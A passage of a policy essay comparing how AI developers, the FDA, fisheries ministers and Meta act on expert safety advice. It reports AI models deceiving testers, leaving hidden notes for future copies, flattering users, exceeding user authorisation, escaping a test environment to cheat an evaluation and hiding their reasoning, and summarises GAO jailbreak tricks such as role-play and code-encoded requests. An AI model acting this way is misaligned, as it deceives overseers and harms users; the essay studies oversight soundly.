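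The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

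Unlike the White House's request to OpenAI, a request from the Commission rests on a published law, with stated grounds and a known penalty. A company can also challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. It can therefore know in advance the consequences of refusing, which was not possible with GPT-5.6.

Under the Act, a developer can still release a model in the EU without prior approval, whereas the FDA must approve a drug before it is sold. The Commission's strongest powers are most useful once a model is on the market. They resemble the FDA's power to restrict drugs on sale, where the agency has been slower to act on its advisers' recommendations. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so there is little record of their use.

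The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts alert the Commission if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may act on an alert but doesn't have to. If the alerts and the Commission's responses are published, researchers could use them to calculate an agreement rate.

### US proposals for mandatory testing

The Trump administration considered compulsory tests before it settled on a voluntary order. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models deployed to federal, state and local governments. Such a rule would work through government purchasing, so a company could still sell untested models to other customers. The June order did not include this requirement.

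Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

Pressure grew after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published a report on 18 November 2026. Its investigators had tried to obtain attack plans from the consumer versions of the four most-used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), every chatbot refused at first. The investigators then used known tricks, such as role-playing, putting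 requests into code and moving towards the goal in small, harmless-looking steps. Each chatbot took under 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO considered viable.

Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who had requested the report, promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, so she can at least hold the hearing.

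The report is good evidence that all four chatbots had weak safeguards in spring 2026, but it doesn't tell us as much about whether mandatory testing would have helped. OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI, while Google DeepMind and xAI signed theirs only in May. GAO did not reveal which company's chatbot produced which plan, so the results can't show whether companies with agreements did better. The tricks were also familiar, and developers could have looked for them without the government's help.

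Hassan's proposal would need to cover more than the current framework, because the executive order's cyber tests wouldn't measure whether a chatbot helps someone plan a bombing. It would also need a rule for what happens when a model does badly. Under a law that required only the test, a developer could receive an alarming result and release the model the next day. Such a law would give the government a complete list of tested models and, if the government published its findings, the first usable record of how often developers release models despite a warning.

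## Outside evaluators and internal safety bodies at AI developers

CAISI and UK AISI give developers test results but, as far as is publicly known, no recommendation on release. People inside the company decide what to do with the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules on who makes that decision, and OpenAI's rules assign an internal group to recommend whether to deploy a model. Its recommendations are the nearest equivalent in AI to an FDA committee's vote, but OpenAI doesn't publish a record of them.

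### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, gives the advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments.

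As at the FDA, one group advises and another decides, but the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are employees of the company that wants to sell the product. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, a company spokesperson said in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Rotation brings in fresh views, but a leader who expects to return to another job in the company may be reluctant to obstruct a launch.

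The board committee is more independent and has some legal backing. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general secured. The commitment limits what directors may consider, but they must still judge whether a particular release serves the mission.

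Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, OpenAI "may" ask independent experts for opinions to help the Safety Advisory Group assess a deployment, but is not required to. The framework prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its model GPT-6 Astra neared the threshold for critical hacking ability. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the company also dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The OECD text is a machine-written summary of press coverage,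 so its details need some caution.

In November OpenAI described a stricter process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Read literally, this makes consulting the group optional, though it could be loose wording in a blog post. If the wording is accurate, OpenAI can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it, as the FDA can.

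### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, colleagues criticise it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

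Adviser and decision-maker are less separate at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because the company's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, proposes changes to it, receives reports that colleagues have broken it and approves deployments under it.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little marginal risk because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now treats reducing risk as a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses alone may let the least careful ones set the pace. European ministers made much the same argument for abandoning the mackerel quota that scientists had advised. Anthropic still commits to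 delaying development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the company has redacted so much that outsiders cannot properly judge the report's conclusions. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this threshold as a very high bar. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's note on the policy change, the Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers.

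A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and has 30 days to comment. Under the ordinary procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report, so the reviewer can criticise a decision but is unlikely to change it. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board sees the report.

Google DeepMind relies on internal approval. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that staff prepare a safety case for a model with a dangerous capability, arguing that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The model goes into general release only if a corporate governance body reviews and approves the case. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended such reviews to some large internal deployments. According to Google (2026), a forum called Launch Review approves model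 releases.

A forum that can refuse a release has more power than an adviser, but its independence depends on who sits on it. Google DeepMind published its latest policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in April 2026. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk called the new governance section thin and criticised the policy for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Without a count of refusals, outsiders can't tell whether the forum is a serious obstacle to a launch or a formality.

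### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote that May that its automated tests had looked good and a small trial had shown users liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

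This was only loosely a permissive departure, because the testers had expressed unease but made no recommendation. OpenAI also had no specific test for flattery at the time, so it was weighing their impression against favourable numbers. FDA vote counts similarly leave out members' misgivings.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was an impression that testers couldn't quantify. This is a better remedy than adding a test for flattery, which would catch only the problem the company already knew about. But outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept the promise only if it reported the later cases in which testers had similar doubts.

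### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. When deception would help it pursue a goal, this version deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading code, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying this version, either publicly or within the company.

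Anthropic reported the advice in the system card, a technical document it published with the model in May 2025. It attributed much of the behaviour to a fault that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, said it had largely corrected the fault, and released a later version.

This case is hard to classify. Anthropic followed Apollo's advice if it applied only to the early version of the model. But if Apollo objected to Claude Opus 4 as a product, Anthropic released it after judging for itself that it had addressed the objection. The system card reported Apollo's verdict only on the early version, so readers could not tell whether Apollo would have supported the release.

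The FDA often does the same, approving a drug on new data after a negative vote without holding a second vote. The comparison gives Anthropic only limited support, because an FDA reviewer has no financial interest in concluding that a sponsor has fixed the problem, whereas Anthropic was judging its own fix. Sending the final version back to Apollo would have shown with little effort whether the fix worked, provided the release schedule left enough time.

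Apollo also advised against internal use. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but rarely when it starts using one internally, so they have no simple way to check whether a developer follows such advice.

### The recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI published a count of the recommendations it adopted from one review. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI can withdraw a ChatGPT update, as it did with GPT-4o, but it can't recall files people have already copied. It therefore tried to estimate the worst a malicious user could do by training the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then testing the result.

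It then asked outside reviewers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, to examine the method. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. The model card that OpenAI published with gpt-oss reports how many it adopted:

| Recommendations | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly urgent | 9 | 3 | 75% |
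| Others | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 11 | 11 | 50% |

OpenAI evidently took account of the reviewers' priorities. Among other changes, it added training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, created a new test of that skill and replaced an outdated virology test. Some of the recommendations it adopted led only to clearer wording in its paper, which is much easier than running a new experiment.

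The 50% figure is not comparable with the FDA's 78% to 88%, because the reviewers were advising on how to test the models, while the FDA's figures concern what to do with a product. A developer could adopt all 22 recommendations on method and still release a model that the reviewers considered dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even the maliciously trained model did not reach OpenAI's High threshold in either field. OpenAI also counted the adopted recommendations itself, as Meta does with the Oversight Board's, but it gave a fuller breakdown than Meta does and described the urgent recommendations it had turned down.

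### GPT-6.1 Astra and other self-imposed delays

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved it, according to Reuters. In internal tests the model had sometimes gone beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI confirmed in a November post that it had held the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

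The decision presumably cost OpenAI sales, so it is evidence that a developer will sometimes act on bad test results. But ignoring them would have been unusually hard at the time. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Another release that went wrong so soon afterwards would have been very damaging.

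It is less clear whether OpenAI followed anyone's advice, because the tests were its own and it has not published what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. The case counts as agreement if the group advised waiting, but as a restrictive departure if the group supported release and executives overruled it. Outsiders would see the same result either way.

Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but not the process behind it. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, said such choices "should not solely depend on the company’s voluntary process", according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's in London, said that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how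 likely this model was to cause harm.

Developers have recently held back several other projects without any published advice:

- On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training used a configuration flaw to reach the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.
- Google initially withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.
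- Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment standards. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described this as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

Two of these three decisions concerned training, not release. The break-in at Hugging Face also happened before OpenAI had released the models involved. Advice given just before a launch comes too late for dangers of this kind. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

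### Staff warnings about unreleased models

Citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, Axios reported in November 2026 that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about the companies' unreleased models. According to Business Today's summary, they were concerned that models had become better at manipulating their training rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions, and that some appeared to hide their reasoning or explain it misleadingly. Some employees thought the companies could still fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety.

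Accounts of the report differ on how strong the staff's warning was. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* says staff warned that the models are too dangerous to release safely, and that some described tests in which the models were at times impossible to control. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports a milder warning, that the models "could become" too capable to release safely. The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff and may not be typical of it. But they had seen models that no outsider could test, so their account deserves some weight.

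OpenAI told Axios that recently introduced, stricter safety rules might delay some of its models. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies as these outlets report them, neither company disputes what staff said about the models. Anthropic's point about internal models is sound, and it strengthens the case for reviewing models before training ends.

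Staff have some formal ways to object. Anthropic's policy gives at least 200 employees access to the unredacted Risk Reports and lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously. It also bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. But the reporting channel covers only breaches of the policy, so a researcher who believes that Anthropic followed its procedure correctly and still reached a dangerous conclusion would have to persuade a manager or go to the press.

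### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers usually study a model briefly, with whatever access the developer allows. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators, and Anthropic is in early talks with other organisations.

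Outside reviewers had limited access in the earlier cases. Apollo saw an early version of a model, and the gpt-oss reviewers saw a draft and some unpublished details. Employee-like access could solve this problem, because an evaluator inside the company can follow a model as it changes and check whether a fix has worked. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

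METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Publication may matter as much as METR's access, since AstraZeneca quickly corrected its vaccine figures once its monitoring board's concerns became public. METR cannot publish everything it learns, because some of it could help attackers or competitors.

METR has no veto, because under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. Anthropic also chose the evaluators, although it says they should not hold equity in the company they are assessing, and its policy on Risk Reports rules out reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. An evaluator that lost its access after a critical report would be much less able to produce the next one. Judging by its record so far, METR seems willing to criticise Anthropic to some extent. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,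 by the blogger thezvi, describes a case in which METR questioned the method of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

### The White House accord and audits in law

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. What auditors see and publish will therefore depend mainly on their agreements with the companies.

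| Outside reviewer | What it can see | What it can publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Results of its risk assessments | None |
| Reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report | The report with only legally necessary redactions | Findings and disagreements, but no confidential details | None |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever the agreement allows | None |

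Illinois has gone further by requiring audits in law. The main advantage of a legal requirement is that a developer can't cancel the audit because it dislikes the auditor. As with mandatory testing, though, requiring an audit doesn't oblige the developer to act on it. The scope of the audit matters just as much. Anthropic already promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, but this review excludes substantive outcomes. An auditor with that brief could find that the company had followed its procedures for a model the auditor thought nobody should release. A stronger law would let auditors examine the risk assessment itself and publish their disagreements before the release.

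In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes federal legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which addresses the problem the company cited when it abandoned its earlier promises. Critics of Anthropic have doubts about the company's own draft bill, which leaked. Thezvi reports that one of them, Nathan Calvin, objects that it would override significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the government to block a model. If Congress passed such a bill, it might displace state requirements like those in Illinois.

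### Why the cases don't give an agreement rate

The public learned of these cases in very different ways:

| Case | Who raised the concern | What the developer did | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Expert testers | Released the update, then withdrew it | OpenAI's explanation, after users had noticed |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research | Released a later version | Anthropic's system card |
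| gpt-oss, August 2025 | METR, SecureBio and others | Adopted 11 of 22 recommendations | OpenAI's model card |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | Shelved the release | Press report, which OpenAI later confirmed |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Employees | Tightened safety requirements at OpenAI | Anonymous sources |

The share of these cases in which a developer accepted advice would not be meaningful, because only Apollo explicitly recommended against deployment. The others gave an impression, suggestions about method, test results and anonymous warnings.

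There is also no list of when advisers supported or opposed an AI release. Daval and colleagues could start from every meeting of the FDA's drug committees, including those whose advice the agency accepted without controversy. In AI, the public learns only of cases that a company chose to describe or could not hide.

This selection could bias the record in either direction. Developers have a reason to publicise advice they followed, which would make them look more compliant than they are. But system cards usually accompany released models, so a project that a company quietly cancelled on its advisers' recommendation may leave no document. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

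OpenAI could report how often its leaders follow internal safety advice more easily than the other developers could, because under its framework the Safety Advisory Group already makes recommendations that leaders either approve or reject. It could publish the yearly number of approvals and rejections, and how many rejections led to looser or stricter decisions than the group recommended, without revealing anything about how its models work.

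## Why advice is followed in some cases and not in others

FDA officials follow their advisers far more often than European fisheries ministers follow theirs. The table compares these two arrangements with the others. "Permitting" here means approving a drug, allowing a larger catch, leaving content up or releasing a model.

| Case | Who decides | Does the decider gain by permitting? | Default | Is the advice public? | Must the decider explain a rejection? | Measured adherence |
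|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | FDA | No sales, but fees from sponsors | Drug stays off the market | Yes | In law, but it seldom does | 79–88% |
| Safety of products on sale | FDA | No sales, but fees from sponsors | Product stays on sale | Yes | In law, but it seldom does | 52% within a year, 88% over a longer period |
| Vaccine schedules | CDC | No | Current schedule stands | Yes | Under CDC guidance, not law | No count, but almost routine before 2025 |
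| Air-quality standards | EPA | No | Current standard stands | Yes | Yes, by law | No count |
| Nuclear weapons sites | Secretary of Energy | Partly, as operator | Work continues | Yes, unless classified | Yes, by law | No count |
| EU fishing quotas | National ministers | Yes, through their fleets | None, since a new quota is due each year | Yes | No specific duty | About 30% of quotas within the advice |
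| Drug trials in progress | Sponsor | Yes | Trial continues | Rarely | Sometimes, to an ethics committee | No count |
| Meta's content rules | Meta | Often | Current rules stand | Yes | Yes, by its own promise | 34% carried out at least in part, with published proof |
| Government tests of AI models | Developer | Yes | Developer can release | Rarely before release | No | No count, and no published advice on release |
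| Outside evaluators of AI models | Developer | Yes | Developer can release | Sometimes | No | No count |
| OpenAI's internal safety group | OpenAI's leaders | Yes | Company policy requires a review | No | No | No count |

The percentages measure different things, so small gaps between them mean nothing. Only four of the eleven rows have a rate, which is too few to estimate how much each possible explanation matters. Readers can still see which cases an explanation fits.

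### What the decision-maker stands to gain

A decision-maker who profits from permitting something has a reason to ignore advice against it, and the measured rates mostly fit this pattern. The FDA, which sells no drugs, follows most of its committees' votes. Ministers whose fishing fleets earn more from a higher quota usually set it above the advised level. Meta, which pays for any change to its platforms, has demonstrably acted on about a third of its board's recommendations.

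The direction of the departures from advice also fits an explanation based on financial stakes. Ministers departed mostly in the financially advantageous direction. By contrast, one year after the vote, the FDA had gone against favourable and unfavourable votes at similar rates, roughly as one would expect of an official with no financial stake in the decision.

Financial interest doesn't explain every case. The FDA was slow to follow its advisers on safety actions, even though it earns nothing from keeping a risky drug on sale. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is another exception, though a weak one because it came so soon after the Hugging Face break-in.

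In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) explained how a difference in interests can make advice less informative even when nobody lies outright. In their model, an expert sends a message about something only he knows, and the decision-maker then acts in a way that affects both. Because their interests differ, the expert divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

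A simplified fisheries example shows why. Suppose the catch a minister would choose if he knew the state of the stock is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the scientist knows the figure, and she wants the catch to be lower than that by an amount *b*. She can say "low" or "high", and she switches between them at some cut-off *t*. On hearing "low", the minister picks the middle of the lower range, *t*/2. On hearing "high", he picks the middle of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. If the true figure is exactly at the cut-off, the scientist must be indifferent between the two messages, so her preferred catch has to lie midway between the minister's two responses:

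*t* − *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ + 2*b*.

If *b* is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.7. The scientist says "low" in 70% of cases, and the minister, who knows this, sets a catch of 0.35, which is higher than the scientist would like for a badly depleted stock. If *b* reaches 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1, so the scientist always says "low" and the minister learns nothing. When *b* is smaller, their interests are closer and the scientist can use more ranges. She can use at most two when *b* is 0.1 and at most seven when it is 0.01.

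AI developers may discount safety testers' warnings in the same way if they believe testers would prefer every release to come later. The model also implies that a developer can learn more from advisers who share its aims, although the public has more reason to trust advisers who don't.

The theory is better at explaining why decision-makers discount advice than why they openly defy it. In the model, advisers lose nothing by sending a message and nobody can check it, whereas ICES publishes its methods and a developer can often rerun a test. In 2025, governments accepted the advised total catch for mackerel and then claimed shares that added up to far more, so disbelief was not the main problem.

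### Reputation as a stake

A decision-maker can also have a stake in its own reputation. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist (not the Carpenter of the fisheries studies), argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA acts to protect its standing with Congress, industry, the media and the public. As Forrest and colleagues summarise his argument, the agency is especially cautious when approving a harmful drug would badly damage that standing, and it uses advisory committees to maintain its credibility.

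The FDA has the legal right to ignore its advisory committees but rarely does. Daval and Kesselheim cite the health policy scholar Jason Schwartz, who observed that because the agency follows its advisers so routinely, any departure attracts extra scrutiny and often allegations of political interference. That reaction helps to explain why the agency keeps following its committees' advice.

Reputation could also explain the slow safety actions, as Zhang suggested. But a theory that explains both caution before approval and delay afterwards is hard to prove wrong. Carpenter had earlier found faster approvals for diseases with more media coverage and wealthier patient groups, so public pressure can also push the agency towards approval. Forrest and colleagues caution that Carpenter led five of the 15 studies they reviewed, and that agreement within one research programme is weaker evidence than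 agreement between independent teams.

AI developers have reputations to protect too, and a disaster traced to an ignored warning would hurt them badly. But ignoring advice damages a company's reputation only if people find out. Developers also have not formed a routine of following testers' advice, so ignoring it wouldn't stand out as it does at the FDA.

### The default

The two FDA rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because the agency, type of adviser and publicity are the same but the default is reversed. Within a year, the FDA was much less likely to follow advice on safety than on approvals.

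Over a longer period, the gap closes, so the default seems to explain delay better than refusal. It does not explain why ministers usually set fishing quotas above the advised level, since they must set new quotas every year.

Delay matters more for AI than for drugs. A drug may stay on sale for decades, so a warning that arrives two years late still protects many patients. But a developer may replace an AI model within months, so advice to restrict it could be irrelevant before anyone acts on it.

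### Publicity and the duty to give reasons

AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis of its vaccine trial within two days of its monitoring board's concerns becoming public. This is the best evidence in the table that publicity makes decision-makers more likely to follow advice. The FDA's high rate of agreement with its advisory committees, which vote in public, is consistent with this.

Publicity alone doesn't seem to be enough to get advice followed. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) has published its advice on fishing quotas for decades, and ministers have set quotas above it most of the time. A minister who wins a larger quota may be criticized by conservationists but thanked by fishing communities, so publicity can reward ministers for departing from the advice. Publicity probably works best when the people watching are harmed by the departure and can do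 something about it, as Medicare did when it limited coverage of aducanumab.

Meta's promise to reply to its Oversight Board within 60 days has led to replies, but not to a high rate of implementation. Organizations can also break such promises when keeping them is inconvenient. Under CDC guidance, a director who disagrees with the vaccine committee sends it a memo, and the committee can revise its advice or explain it further. If they still disagree, the agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register* with 30 days for public comment. Daval and Kesselheim found no such notice for Director Walensky's 2021 decision to overrule the committee on COVID-19 boosters.

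The law requires the FDA to refer drugs with new active ingredients to a committee or summarise its reasons for not doing so, but even this legal duty can become a formality. According to Daval and Kesselheim, the summary is often a single sentence. When the agency granted accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in January 2023, it wrote only that the drug raised no new or unexpected safety or efficacy issues for its class, which included aducanumab. The FDA held a committee meeting on lecanemab that June, before converting the approval to an ordinary one.

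The EPA and the Secretary of Energy have the strongest legal duties to explain in the table, but neither has a measured rate of following advice. Daval and Kesselheim write that the EPA frequently accepts its clean-air committee's recommendations, but they knew of no study of how often it departs from them. It is therefore unclear whether a strict legal duty to explain makes decision-makers follow advice, though such a duty does produce a record, which AI lacks.

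### Who sets the questions and chooses the advisers

The FDA chooses which drugs its committees see and what to ask about them, and it agrees with their advice at a high rate. Fisheries ministers choose neither the questions nor the scientists at ICES, and their rate is low. Meta's rate is also low, and its Oversight Board picks its own cases and writes its own recommendations. After Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee's members, all four changes the government adopted followed the committee's advice.

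Control therefore fits the measured rates about as well as financial stake does, and the two overlap too much to be separated using the table. But control does not guarantee agreement. FDA staff wrote the questions on aducanumab and shared a favourable briefing document with Biogen, and the committee still voted against the drug.

Selection can also have the opposite effect. According to Forrest and colleagues, Lavertu and Weimer found that the FDA often sought advice when it was reviewing a new kind of drug, when the political stakes were higher or when its own capacity was limited. Experts are more likely to disagree about such cases.

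AI developers usually choose the evaluators, the version of the model and the time allowed for testing. If a developer published a 90% rate of agreement with evaluators' advice, that might mean it listened well, or that it asked few questions likely to bring unwelcome advice.

### Why the FDA's 88% is not a forecast for AI developers

The FDA is a regulator that rules on other organizations' products, whereas an AI developer makes the final decision about its own. How often drug companies would follow the advisory committees if they had the final decision is therefore more relevant to AI than how often the FDA follows them.

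Nobody has measured how often drug companies would follow committee advice if they were free to decide, as AI developers are. Companies had applied to sell all 60 of the drugs that committees opposed, and the FDA approved 20. If the decision had been theirs, the companies would probably have put many more on sale. Biogen, for example, kept seeking approval for aducanumab after the committee had rejected the main evidence for it.

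An AI developer usually knows more about its model than an outside tester does. FDA officials who overrule a committee have largely the same trial data as its members, and outsiders can check the officials' reasons against a public briefing document. An AI developer can answer a tester's concern by citing internal results that nobody else has seen.

Some differences could make expert advice easier to follow in AI. A developer can sometimes fix a problem in days, whereas a drug company can't redesign a molecule after a bad vote. Many of the people who train models also care about safety, and some joined these companies because of it. But neither point justifies applying another field's rate to AI. Meta and the fisheries ministers have incentives closer to those of AI developers, and their rates are much lower. Those rates aren't forecasts for AI either, since they measure policy changes and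 tonnages rather than product releases.

### Five developers and the same finding

When several companies decide separately, at least one may not follow advice even if each is likely to. Suppose five developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and outside testers advise all five to hold back. If each developer follows the advice with probability *p*, independently of the others, all five hold back with probability *p*⁵. For illustration, *p* could be 88% or 67%, based on the FDA's record after unfavourable votes. It was still withholding approval in 88% of cases after one year, and in 67% by November 2022.

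| Chance that each developer heeds the advice | All five hold back | At least one releases | Average number that release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 88% | 53% | 47% | 0.6 |
| 67% | 14% | 86% | 1.7 |

If five developers each have an independent 88% chance of following advice not to release, all five hold back in only about half of cases. At 67%, all five hold back in about one case in seven. For a nine in ten chance that none releases, each would have to follow the advice 98% of the time.

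These rates come from a regulator that doesn't sell the product, so they may be far too high for developers. The assumption that developers decide independently is also doubtful. Those who receive the same finding will tend to react alike, because a clear result alarms everyone. Suppose half of all findings are so clear that every developer heeds them, and each developer heeds the rest 76% of the time. Each developer still heeds 88% of findings on average, but all five now hold back in about 63% of cases.

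Competition could make the outcome worse. Once one developer releases its model, the others lose sales by waiting and can argue that their restraint no longer protects anyone. The EU abandoned its stricter mackerel limit for a similar reason. In the 47% of cases where at least one developer releases its model, the number that eventually do so could be closer to five than to one.

The harm from a single release depends on the type of risk. If a model flatters its users, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so caution by four out of five developers prevents much of it. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a single release may be enough to lead to an attack.

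### The case for voluntary advice

Developers have their own reasons to heed warnings, since ignoring them could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or stricter laws. OpenAI, for example, fixed the weaknesses CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. Voluntary testing also gives companies a reason to be open. If a bad result could block a product, they might show testers less and argue more about the method.

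Supporters of this position can also point to existing law. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes libertarian writers who would rely on self-regulation, legal duties of care and liability for harm. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) would by default use existing laws within each industry. He thinks requiring companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors is practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough.

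Testers don't yet agree on which results should stop a release. This is a serious problem, but it also affects voluntary advice, which leaves the decision to the developer. Liability works poorly for the worst cases, since a company can't compensate people for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

### The case for binding approval

Binding approval would put all five developers under the same rule, so none could gain by going first. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to block later steps based on the results. They argue that the two powers reinforce each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results for its decision, and the company runs more tests than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than its own.

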